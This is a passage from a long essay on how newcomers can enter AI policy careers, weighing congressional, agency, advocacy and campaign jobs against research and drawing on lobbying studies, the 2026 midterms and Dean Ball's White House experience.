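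The three researchers drew on classrooms, so applying their method to Congress is an extrapolation. They also say that when people learn at work, their tasks depend on the job's needs, which they call "one of the great inefficiencies of traditional apprenticeship." A teacher would give the newcomer an easy hearing before a hard one, whereas Anna Nickelson, the TechCongress fellow, had to deal with a flood in New Mexico. The researchers also think people who read actively, testing their understanding as they go, learn things that no apprenticeship can teach, which supports starting with research training.

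### A first job that has nothing to do with AI

Arshi Siddiqui arrived in Congress at 24 with a new law degree and $100,000 of debt, and her first job was answering phones and sorting mail. By 2018 she was a partner at Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm. In *This Is DC's Unsung Skill From the Capitol to K Street*, Siddiqui (2018) says the lessons of her first eight months in Congress still shape the career advice she gives. Her account is useful because she has no connection with the AI safety organisations that publish most of the advice in this field. But it is an account of success, and people who started in similar jobs and then left Washington rarely publish theirs.

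80,000 Hours gives similar advice to people who want to work on AI. It warns them early on against "tunnel vision" about AI jobs, and suggests judging a job by whom they would meet, what skills and knowledge they would gain, and how other employers would regard it. An intern in Congress may gain tacit knowledge, contacts and a credential worth more than an AI job that lacks them, even though the intern won't specialise in AI risk.

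The way Congress hires is also a practical reason to start inside, even in a job that doesn't cover AI. Offices fill many jobs through people they know and often promote from within, so the first job is the hardest to get, and adding a subject later is easier. For example, a legislative assistant hired to cover tax might work with the colleague who handles AI on a bill about tax credits for data centres. Turnover is high, and when that colleague leaves, the assistant is the natural person to take over AI, possibly before an applicant who held out for an AI post has found one.

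The main drawback of starting in a junior congressional job is the time it takes to advance. Going from staff assistant to legislative assistant might take two to three years in the House and three to five in the Senate. 80,000 Hours advises readers who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years to focus on AI sooner. On that timeline, a newcomer who starts as a Senate staff assistant could spend most of those years working toward a promotion. Those who get a placement fellowship such as Horizon or TechCongress avoid the wait. For everyone else, the case for starting in a job outside AI depends partly on how soon they expect the major decisions.

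Some people in AI governance advise newcomers more broadly to train first in an ordinary institution outside the AI safety community. They complain that career advisers steer promising people towards founding new organisations or living on grants, and that newcomers hear a lot about a few AI safety groups and very little about the OECD or EU institutions. A European could apply for the European Commission's paid five-month Blue Book traineeship and learn how officials consult other departments on a draft, for example about fisheries.

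Apprenticeship theory supports this advice up to a point. Newcomers need someone to watch, and a two-year-old organisation whose staff are all under thirty may have nobody who has ever taken a rule through an agency. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, though. People who give the advice say that most people who have done well in AI governance spent at least a year elsewhere, but the same could be true of people who did badly. The argument against starting at a think tank like CSET is also weaker, because a newcomer could learn from former officials there.

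### Objections

Junior staff in Congress cover many subjects thinly. 80,000 Hours calls their portfolios "mile-wide," and a legislative assistant who handles health, transport and AI will have little time to read about model evaluations. Supporters of starting in government reply that the breadth is useful, because the budget process or a committee's rules work in much the same way whatever the subject. 80,000 Hours adds that three years in Congress often signals deeper applied know-how to employers than three years at a think tank. But the former staffer may know more than the think tank researcher about passing a bill and still know less about what should be in it. The breadth is therefore a drawback for anyone who hopes to become an expert on AI in a first job. Moving to a committee later helps, since committee staff have narrower portfolios.

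The more serious worry is that newcomers may learn nothing in a busy office. For *State of the Congress* (2017), the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, asked senior staffers how well Congress works. Only 5 percent were very satisfied with their chamber's support for staff, which includes training and professional development, according to the Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*. Conditions may have improved since then. The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship* reports that many measures of Congress's capacity rose between early 2022 and late 2023. But the foundation's later survey, *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), also found that many senior staffers showed signs that may lead to burnout, and exhausted people rarely explain their edits. That survey drew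 only 138 responses from more than 2,700 invitations, so both the improvement and the signs of burnout are uncertain.

Offices also differ greatly. Joel Burke, another TechCongress fellow, compares Congress to hundreds of small businesses. A fellow may work for a new House member who is still learning the job, or on a committee with veteran staff to learn from. Burke's description suggests that "work in Congress" is too vague to be good career advice. Newcomers can improve their chances of a good placement by talking to former interns before accepting a post. The internship guide lists some rough signs of a good programme, including pay, a well-run interview and events for interns. These checks lower the risk for people who can choose between offices, but many beginners apply widely and take the only offer they get, so the objection still applies to them.

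80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion is slow. It also considers political appointees more influential, since they set an agency's direction while civil servants mostly carry it out. The advice makes exceptions for people with a lot of career capital from elsewhere and for civil servants who are already fairly senior.

This advice is in tension with the bottleneck argument. If good policies get stuck at implementation, the people who implement them ought to matter, and most of them are civil servants. 80,000 Hours says on the same page that fairly junior people can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to experts such as agency employees. A new analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security who drafts guidance on chip licences works at the bottleneck. The two positions are compatible if most low-level jobs are nothing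 like that one, which seems likely, but then the advice should depend on the job.

The objection is also about influence, and a newcomer may care more about learning. People in agencies usually have narrower portfolios, more expert colleagues and more regular hours than congressional staff, so an agency could be a better place to learn one subject well. Agencies hire slowly, though, and one of the better routes into them has closed. *Congressional staffing* recommended the Presidential Management Fellows program over most jobs in Congress. The program put people with advanced degrees on a faster track in federal agencies, but President Trump ordered an end to it in February 2025.

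So the advice looks right for an American who wants to reach a senior post quickly and has no particular agency job in mind. It is less persuasive for someone who has an offer from an office that works on AI and plans to leave after two or three years. It doesn't apply to Congress, where strong performers can rise fast, though nearly all the jobs are partisan. It also doesn't fully apply in other countries. Britain's Civil Service Fast Stream moves graduates through several postings to prepare them for leadership, so a beginner can join the civil service without starting at the bottom and waiting for slow promotions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is also part of a government department, but many of its research posts require technical skills that a new politics graduate won't have.

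## The case for starting in campaigns and advocacy

When a bill stalls for lack of votes, someone has to change legislators' minds, as advocates try to do, or replace the legislators, as election campaigns try to do. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argued that people who want to govern AI put far too little effort into this kind of work.

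Green-Lowe begins with the companies' incentives. An executive who releases a model early collects much of the profit and credit if it goes well, while the public bears most of the harm if it goes badly. Carmakers once sold cars without seat belts for similar reasons. Green-Lowe thinks people already understand this problem well enough, so another paper about it won't change what companies do. Governments can change companies' behavior by changing what they stand to lose, but somebody has to persuade governments to act. On this view, research is useful mainly when it helps advocates persuade.

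Green-Lowe sorts the work by its distance from those incentives. Legislators, regulators and judges act on them directly, and advocates are one step away. People who draft model bills are two steps away, those who comment on the drafts are three, and those who write general papers about AI's risks or economic effects are at least four. He compares the field to a building site, where one full-time surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but a crew of two would be foolish to turn one of its builders into a surveyor.

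The comparison assumes that research reaches policy only through advocates, which isn't always true. Saif Khan and several of his CSET colleagues took what they knew about chips into government themselves. But most researchers don't get White House jobs, and Green-Lowe's own meetings suggest that many offices lack basic information. He came across two gaps that could be filled without new research. In December 2024, he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the head of a member's district office asked him for something to help explain what a data centre is.

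### Three researchers for each advocate

Green-Lowe estimated the number of researchers and advocates using organisations' public websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher," "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. He divided managers' time between the two groups and allocated support staff according to their organisation's main work. This gave him the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, a ratio of about 3.6 to one, which he usually rounds down to three to one.

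The count leaves out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who wants AI left entirely to companies. It also leaves out researchers based in Britain, where GovAI alone had 32 research posts. Much of their work applies to the United States, and including them would have raised the ratio. Green-Lowe also excluded the ten people at his own group, but even counting them all as advocates would have left the ratio at about 3.1.

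Job titles are a bigger problem, because they can hide advocacy. Todd Moss's one-page memos are meant to persuade a particular official, yet a think tank "fellow" who wrote them would count as a researcher. Green-Lowe makes some allowance for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional, which leaves roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates. But if a fifth of his researchers spend most of their time briefing officials, the ratio drops to about 1.7 researchers per advocate. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is so, because he shares his list only on request and with people he trusts. He also had a stake in the answer, since most of the field's large donors had declined to fund his group and he expected its staff to lose their jobs.

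The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, also made this argument in mid-2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He repeats Green-Lowe's figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate, so it is not a second measurement. He would prefer a ratio close to one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. He tells readers to discount his view because his think tank does this kind of work, though he also regards his two years of meetings as evidence.

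From those meetings, he guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. He also cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. Of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Another of his figures, from a search of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation, was weaker. He found the word "takeover" in one submission, but a reader who used an AI model to search for the idea rather than the word found 108 that expressed concern about loss of control or something similar. The head of CeSIA added the correction but noted that only about nine of the submissions discussed extinction or anything comparable.

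Policymakers probably hear much less from people worried about AI than from people who sell it. It's less clear that moving researchers into advocacy is the remedy, since the CeSIA essay also recommends research, for example on which explanations of AI risk persuade a minister's adviser.

### Whether a beginner can fill the gap

A shortage of advocates doesn't show that a newcomer should start as one. In Green-Lowe's building-site analogy, a surveyor who switches to carpentry spends six months learning it first. Green-Lowe thinks the switch is still worthwhile, but the analogy doesn't specify where people should learn to be advocates. They might learn in a legislator's office, or by studying AI until they have something to say.

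80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* accepts that there is a shortage, citing a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the area with the fewest resources relative to its importance. But it says the best preparation is a staff job in Congress, the executive branch or a state official's office, followed by public relations or communications. Advocacy groups often want people who have met with lobbyists about bills while working in government. The guide also says that moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than the reverse. It suggests that people without relevant experience spend a year gaining some, because there are still few jobs.

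So the shortage seems to be mainly of people who already know how legislatures work. If a graduate reads that the field needs advocates, applies to seven groups and hears nothing back, the groups may still need advocates, but ones who already have that knowledge.

Deep knowledge of AI may matter less. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants can overestimate how much of it they need, and the head of CeSIA thinks the bar for advocacy in general is lower than people assume. He cites Samuel Buteau, who worked alone in Canada for the advocacy group ControlAI. Buteau persuaded members of Parliament from several parties to sign a public statement and triggered a series of hearings on superintelligence. His success is encouraging, but we can't tell from one case how a typical beginner would do.

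Beginners can also do damage. Legislative staff have little time, and one badly run meeting can make them less willing to see the next group that calls about AI. A newcomer probably shouldn't meet a committee's chief counsel alone, but could safely organise volunteers, write phone scripts, or take notes while a former staffer leads the meeting.

With that kind of supervision, an advocacy group can be a good place to learn. Green-Lowe points out that full-time advocates give the same short pitch over and over, watch people's faces, and change whatever isn't working. Somebody who has explained model testing to a hundred congressional aides will know which sentence confuses them, unlike a researcher who visits Capitol Hill twice a year.

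Advocates also learn patience. The head of CeSIA cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, far too little to turn an opponent into a supporter. He concludes that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message several times from people who don't work together. A junior advocate may therefore spend a year on meetings without knowing which of them mattered.

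Green-Lowe suggests a smaller change for people who want to stay in research. After four weeks on a paper, they should spend another eight hours trying to get it to someone with the authority to act on it. A newcomer at a think tank could do this with a first paper and learn something about advocacy without changing jobs.

### What election campaigns teach

According to 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics*, campaign jobs require no particular degree or experience, and volunteers can often start within a few weeks. Departments include field work (finding voters and talking to them), fundraising, communications, data and research. Staffs are small except in the largest races, so a junior person can often take on a job that they notice nobody is doing.

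The most useful lesson for policy work may be how to argue from someone else's point of view. When politically engaged people are asked what a candidate should say, they tend to name the argument that persuades them. 80,000 Hours calls this the pundit's fallacy and thinks people who can avoid it are rarer than you might expect. A newcomer worried about superintelligence will canvass many voters who would rather talk about electricity bills. If she learns to start with their bills and bring up data centres later, she'll be better at talking to legislators, who have to win those people's votes.

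Campaigns teach much less about making policy. A field organiser doesn't learn how a committee amends a bill or what makes a safety test reliable. The election result is also weak evidence of how well any one person worked, since it depends mostly on the candidate, the district and the national mood. In 2017 a tied race left control of Virginia's lower house to a random draw. Almost any competent volunteer on the winning side could claim to have made the difference, but had no way to prove it.

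Campaign work can lead quickly to a job in a legislature, because many winning candidates hire their campaign staff. A new member has to fill an office quickly and already knows who works hard. Julie Chon reached the Senate Banking Committee by way of a presidential campaign, though her background in finance must have helped. Campaign experience may lead more easily to press work than to work on legislation, judging by which congressional job advertisements mention it.

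80,000 Hours lists electoral work as "recommended" and advocacy as only "sometimes recommended," depending on personal fit. However, it investigated electoral work less thoroughly than advocacy. It thinks electoral work suits adaptable people who communicate well and can put up with low pay and sudden changes of plan. It suggests that people who are a little wary of politics may do better, because they are less prone to wishful thinking and value drift.

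It also recommends campaigns to people who expect very powerful AI soon, since they can start within months and see a result in a year or two. Whether they can depends on the election calendar. Someone who starts now has just missed the congressional elections, and the next ones are in November 2028. Presidential campaigns will hire well before then, and a few states, including Virginia, vote in 2027.

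The case that 80,000 Hours makes for campaign work is mostly about who holds power, not about training. It cites Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills as a state senator. A different Democrat in the same safe seat might not have written them. If influencing who holds power is the reason to work on a campaign, the choice of candidate matters more than anything a newcomer learns there, but charity law prevents 80,000 Hours from recommending candidates or parties.

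### The 2026 midterms

The elections of November 2026 were the first in which large campaign groups spent heavily on AI. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

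Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Trackers' estimates of total spending by AI super PACs range from $72 million to $79 million.

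*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered and won mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found much the same pattern across AI and cryptocurrency groups, which together spent $250 million.

Hashim's claim that the safety groups "won big" needs some qualification. Public First has one arm for each party. The Democrats it backed in the general election won, including Wiener, who is going to Congress, but most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage, discussing other groups that opposed the industry, warns that the effect of money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Public First also lost its most expensive race. In June it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier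 AI law, in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

These results are little help in judging campaigns as a first job. A super PAC spends much of its money on advertising, and election law limits how far it can coordinate that spending with a candidate. An analyst there may learn a lot about voters without meeting the candidate, whose office might later hire her. If the candidate wins, a field organiser on the candidate's staff is better placed to get a job in that office.

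It is also too early to say whether people who worked on AI in these campaigns have moved into policy jobs, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January. There should be openings, though Newhouse (2026), in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, reports that lawmakers want applicants with agency experience, which could improve Congress's oversight of government programs. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas on matters such as chip exports.

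Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is hiring a fellow to work only on AI, apparently the first time a House member has hired directly for such a post. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that he wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security; campaign experience isn't on the list. One vacancy is weak evidence, but it fits the general pattern. A campaign can get someone into a new member's office as a generalist, while specialist AI posts may go to people who already know the subject or have worked at an agency that Congress wants to question.

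### The costs of taking a side

Critics of early advocacy worry that it produces laws too soon. According to the CeSIA essay, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks that rushing to act will lock in bad rules. The essay replies that the disagreement is ultimately about how likely a disaster is, and that if the chance of AI taking control from people is close to even, doing nothing is far riskier than passing a flawed law. Green-Lowe's answer depends less on a particular probability. He wants companies to get a second opinion from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a protected whistleblower before they release their largest models, and he thinks almost any version of this would be better than none.

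Both replies make a stronger case for government action in general than for any particular bill. A company that pays for a useless audit loses money and may look safer than it is. A beginner at an advocacy group isn't well placed to notice this kind of problem, because the job is to defend a position someone else chose.

California's experience offers some support to both sides. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Advocacy groups helped get it through the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and appointed a panel to propose an alternative. The panel's report became the model for SB 53, a weaker law focused on transparency. 80,000 Hours says the coalition from the first fight made it possible to pass SB 53 quickly. If SB 1047 was a mistake, the veto kept it from becoming law. Advocates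 also prompted the research Newsom relied on by forcing the issue, though they could not have won without that research.

Another drawback is that officials may stop treating an advocate as a neutral expert. The head of CeSIA says he feels this himself. International institutions invite his think tank to technical meetings partly because it looks like a research body, and he thinks groups that only do advocacy can only get so far there. CeSIA removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional, a decision he now regrets. Still, he says that a mature field has room for both insiders and outsiders, and that speaking frankly about AI has become much easier.

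That may be a good answer for the field, but it doesn't help the person who ends up as the outsider. A 23-year-old who organises a protest against a company could find it harder to get a job evaluating that company's models for the government. Someone who wants to be an impartial technical adviser has good reason to do that work before going into advocacy.

Campaign work is also insecure. The jobs end on election day, often require a move, and rarely pay well. 80,000 Hours replies that party committees, polling firms and super PACs offer steadier work, and that there is less competition because so few people will accept the conditions. Less competition may be little comfort to someone who has rent to pay. Jobs in advocacy can be precarious too, as Green-Lowe's staff found. A newcomer with savings and no dependants can take that risk more easily than one with student debt.

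People who take these jobs get a party label that outlasts the job. 80,000 Hours warns that working for a Republican makes it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa, and that the label can also matter at some think tanks. Someone who wants to work in Congress will almost certainly have to pick a party anyway, so they give up little by joining a campaign first. The label is a bigger drawback for someone who hopes to work at a nonpartisan think tank, or who wants to be able to serve under whichever party holds the White House.

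For now, a Democratic background helps with the many new jobs in Congress and rules out most political appointments until at least January 2029. A Republican background does roughly the opposite, but it may be more useful in AI policy than the party's seat count suggests. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that House members founded a caucus on AI safety in November, and that seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans. Moran is one of its three chairs. Any bill the caucus writes will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, so a conservative who understands AI could be more useful to the field than another Democrat.

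Choosing a party because its candidates are short of AI staff is a bad idea for someone who disagrees with them on most other issues, since the campaign will involve all of those issues and AI may hardly come up. People who haven't settled on a party can look for an advocacy group that works with both, since bills on AI whistleblowers and on testing before release have had sponsors from both parties. Anyone tempted by a particular campaign should first ask someone who hires for the job they want next whether having worked on it would count against them.

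## Whether time in government adds contacts, knowledge or skill

Employers may value government experience for different reasons. A lobbying firm might want a former aide's contacts, while a think tank might want someone who knows how a committee works or who has practised getting a reluctant agency to agree to something. These differences affect whether and when a newcomer should go into government.

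Contacts lose value when people leave office, so someone who works in Congress at 23 mainly to meet people may find few of them still there ten years later. Knowledge of procedure lasts longer, but a course or a former official can teach much of it. Skill at negotiating or drafting may come only with practice, as apprenticeship theory predicts. If so, the need for practice would be the best reason to start in government early.

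Most of the evidence is about lobbyists, because a 1995 disclosure law makes them report their clients and fees. Economists can use the reports to estimate what clients will pay for different kinds of experience. Nobody seems to have comparable data on people who work on AI policy.

### What clients pay former staff for

A former Senate aide who earns a lot as a lobbyist may have good contacts or understand the Senate well, or she may have been unusually able before she worked there. Lobbyists tend to say that knowledge matters most, and they rated it above contacts in a 1980s survey, but they have an obvious reason to say so.

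Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the value of contacts from that of knowledge and skill by tracking the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist lost a contact in power but still knew as much about Congress. Revenue fell by 24 percent at once and stayed down. Their earlier account of the research, *The Power of K Street*, put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice and said it lasted at least three years. Losing a senior or powerful politician cost more.

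The staff's revenue dropped suddenly when the politician left. If it had fallen only because politicians in decline attract weaker staff, the drop would probably have been gradual. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a working version of the study that found the same drop for a small group of senators who left unexpectedly.

On average, the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after losing the senator, so the study doesn't show that the value of government experience comes entirely from contacts. Knowledge and skill may account for some of what they kept, and so may their contacts with other senators and with staff, but the study can't separate their effects.

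In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), Joshua McCrain matched lobbying reports to congressional employment records and found that former staffers are worth more than other lobbyists mainly because of their ties to former colleagues in Congress. In *Cashing In On Connections*, a summary of the research, McCrain says that experience on Capitol Hill can bring in hundreds of thousands of extra dollars, depending on whom the lobbyist knows.

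This is fairly good news for newcomers, who may rarely speak to the senator but will meet plenty of other aides. Some of those aides will move to other offices and still be in Congress after the senator retires. But most won't stay long. The average House staffer leaves after just over two years (Kao and Ji, 2025, *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*).

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used data on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 to study whether lobbyists stick to issues or to politicians. They counted a lobbyist as connected to any politician whose campaign the lobbyist had given money to, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work each year, by dollar value, was on the same issue.

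The study also found that when a politician moved from, say, a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start working on defence. The overlap between a politician's new issues and a lobbyist's was 17 to 77 percent higher if the two were connected, depending on the statistical controls. A lobbyist who switches from health to defence to follow a politician is probably not being paid for knowledge of health.

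Knowledge did matter to some extent. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but they were more willing to deal with lobbyists from the other party who were specialists. Among the nonspecialists connected to a typical politician, about 17 percent belonged to the other party, compared with about 26 percent among the specialists. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians wanted information from the specialists, since a politician who only wanted to trade favours would have no particular reason to prefer specialists when dealing with the other party's lobbyists.

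Clients still paid more for connections. A lobbying contract cost 8 to 10 percent more if the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 percent more if it included a relevant specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated the value of individual lobbyists, specialists earned no premium. Once they took connections into account, having been a congressional aide added nothing, but White House experience still added 12 to 15 percent.

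These prices reflect scarcity, which doesn't always match usefulness. A client who needs to understand chip manufacturing can hire a professor, but is less likely to find one who is also an old friend of the committee chair. The label "specialist" is based on what people worked on, so an engineer who lobbied on ten different subjects would count as a nonspecialist regardless of what she knew. Campaign donations are also a rough measure of connection, since they picked up only about 40 percent of the known pairs of former aides and their old bosses.

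Contacts and knowledge are also hard to separate. Bertrand and colleagues point out that connected lobbyists may be valuable because they know a politician's constituency well, or because the politician trusts what they say. A former staffer who knows which arguments irritate her old boss has both a contact and knowledge, and both lose most of their value when he retires.

Later research mostly supports the importance of contacts. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) studied the reverse move, using 815 lobbyists who left their firms for government jobs. Such a firm loses the employee's knowledge and skill but gains a contact in government. Its revenue rose by about 36 percent, or $320,000 a year. The increase was around 40 percent when the lobbyist went to Congress and around 20 percent when the lobbyist went to an agency. Better skills at the firm are unlikely to explain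 this, though the former colleague may have passed on useful information.

Egerod and McCrain also warn that the usual statistical methods can give biased results, or even get the direction of an effect wrong, because lobbyists and firms gain and lose contacts at different times. They instead compared each firm with similar firms that had the same history of contacts up to that point. The direction found in earlier studies has held up, but their exact figures should be treated with some caution.

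The disclosure reports also omit some former officials, who can advise a lobbying firm without registering as lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) found that a firm's revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when such people joined.

There is also some evidence for ability. *Exit Strategy*, by Shepherd and You, found that members of Congress got more legislative work done when they had staffers who later became lobbyists, especially in those staffers' last terms. Lobbying firms may be hiring people who were good at the job, or staffers who want to leave may be working harder to get noticed. In both cases the firms are paying for something besides contacts. Some political scientists also think clients pay former staffers to help them understand an unpredictable policy process. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street*, by Ban, Palmer and Schneer, helps develop this view.

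### What experienced staff add to an office

The amount clients pay a former aide is an indirect measure of what the aide learned. A more direct test is whether legislators get more done when their staff have more experience.

In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) used records of House staff from 1994 to 2013 to check whether the same member did better in periods when their legislative staff had more total years of congressional experience. They scored each member on how many bills the member introduced and how far those bills got, with more weight for significant ones.

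On average, the benefit of staff experience was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.11, when researchers usually want a value below 0.05). Committee chairs and new members benefited a great deal. For a first-term member, five more years of combined staff experience was associated with a score about 11 percent higher. The benefit had disappeared by the third term, perhaps because members had by then learned what their staff knew.

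The clearest result was that a member's score was about 17 percent higher, with a plausible range from 5 to 29 percent, when the most experienced staffer in the office had five more years of experience. Spending more on legislative staff or hiring more of them made no measurable difference. One aide with ten years in Congress seems to help a legislator more than several with two years each. Crosson and colleagues suggest that staff may have a lot to learn early on, and that many leave before what they learn becomes useful.

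That fits the idea that skill needs practice, and implies that it needs a lot. But an aide with ten years in Congress also has ten years of contacts, and the study doesn't show whether the skill or the contacts help bills advance. Comparing members with themselves over time rules out the explanation that some members simply care more about legislation than others, but a member might still keep an experienced aide on because an ambitious bill is coming up.

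The result for new members also matters to campaign workers who follow a winning candidate to Washington. Crosson and colleagues estimate that a first-term member whose legislative staff have a combined 20 years of experience scores more than 50 percent higher than one who gives those jobs to campaign workers. This estimate is less reliable because it compares different members. Still, a newcomer who gets a job this way may have real responsibility within weeks and nobody in the office to learn from.

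Kao and Ji are the newest to challenge the view that staff have little to offer except contacts. They used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover about 15,000 staffers, roughly 2,800 of whom changed offices. Staffers don't sign the bills they draft, so the researchers looked at how many bills offices produced before and after staffers moved. If an office produces more bills after a staffer arrives, and her old office produces fewer, she was probably good at producing bills.

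By one estimate, staff account for at least 40 percent of the gap between high-output and low-output offices in the number of bills. They account for only 20 to 25 percent of the gap in getting bills out of committee or through a vote of the House, stages at which committee staff and party leaders matter more. The effect appeared as soon as a staffer joined and lasted until she left, which suggests that good staffers take something with them from office to office.

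Kao and Ji's estimate may partly reflect contacts. They say it covers everything that travels with a staffer, including lobbyists who follow her to the new office with ideas for bills, or even finished drafts. Although the study is strong evidence that staff matter, it can't show whether a staffer became good in Congress or was already good when she arrived, because the method gives each staffer one fixed level of productivity.

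Some evidence about training comes from elected politicians. According to Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership*, members of Congress who once served in a professional state legislature, with proper staff and long sessions, are more effective than members without that training. Those from part-time legislatures with little staff do worse than people who never served in a state legislature at all. Extra contacts should not make anyone worse at the job, so bad habits seem a better explanation, though part-time legislatures may also attract different people. If the same is true of staff, a year in a badly run office could be worse preparation than a year elsewhere.

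### What one or two years can add

These findings only partly apply to someone who plans to spend a year or two in a congressional office and then work on AI policy. The lobbyists in the studies had access they could sell to clients. A legislative correspondent who leaves after eighteen months probably has much less of it, and a think tank researcher isn't usually trying to sell access.

Her contacts can still be modestly useful. A researcher with a friend on a committee's staff can phone to ask whether a bill's text is still open to changes, which may save her a month's work. How long such a contact stays useful depends on the friend's career and on elections. Bertrand and colleagues found that Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30 percent more revenue than Democratic ones when Republicans held power. Someone who spent two years on one party's House committee staff can expect those contacts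 to lose some of their value when the other party wins the House.

Contacts among civil servants in the agencies may last longer. Lobbying clients seem to value them less than contacts in Congress, but their preferences are a poor guide for newcomers to AI governance. Someone who studies how the Commerce Department licenses chip exports would probably learn more from one analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security than from five Senate aides.

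Knowledge of how an office works probably comes fastest. After a year of writing memos for hearings, a newcomer will know the calendar and who decides what. She could probably have learned most of that from a supervisor who used to work in government, though her own knowledge would be more recent. None of these studies measured how much a supervisor could have taught her.

Crosson and colleagues found that staff needed many years of experience before they made a visible difference to a legislator's results. That makes a short stay look least useful for building skill, but they measured what the legislator achieved, not what the staff learned. A first-year medical student learns a great deal without improving a hospital's survival rates. A year or two may well be enough to learn the basics of drafting and negotiating, but too short to become the person a committee chair relies on.

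When to enter government therefore depends on what a newcomer wants from it. Someone who mainly needs contacts should go in shortly before using them, because contacts fade. Someone who wants to become good at moving legislation should start earlier and expect to stay well past the two-year average.

### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

None of these studies follows a researcher into government to see which parts of the job go well, but Dean Ball has described his own experience in some detail. He spent about ten years at policy think tanks and began writing about AI full time in 2024. After that year's presidential election, he published an essay on what the new administration should do. People about to join the administration contacted him, as he recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, and he became a senior policy adviser at the White House Office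 of Science and Technology Policy. In his four months there in 2025, he led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan.

Ball says in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he wrote a first draft in roughly his first two weeks, and that it differed little from the version the White House published in July. He found the writing by far the easiest part. The hard part was "clearance", getting the relevant agencies to agree to the text by a deadline.

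To get clearance, Ball had to work out which agencies mattered and find someone in each who would help. He also had to understand what that person and the agency wanted, and where this clashed with other agencies' aims. He tried to settle the main points privately so that the agencies could spend the meeting on details. Todd Moss, the former State Department official, describes interagency meetings much the same way.

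Ball calls his first interagency meeting a "disaster" and says a very competent colleague from the West Wing saved it. By the second or third, he was getting better at running them, and after the fourth, a veteran staffer congratulated him.

Meanwhile he had less and less time to think. Requests came in about a speech an official was giving in Indonesia the next day, or about what the United States should ask of a visiting delegation. He says a new staffer might have 20 or 30 minutes for each request on the first day, closer to ten by the second week, and five at best by the end of the first month.

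Much of Ball's experience supports the case for starting with research. He could write the plan in two weeks because he already knew most of what he wanted to say, and he advises others to have their policy ideas "pretty well baked" before they enter government. That is close to Kissinger's point about intellectual capital. Ball's published writing also got him the job and the contacts that led to it, though he had never held a federal post. He learned to run the meetings within four months, which suggests that a researcher can learn at least some of the practical skills later.

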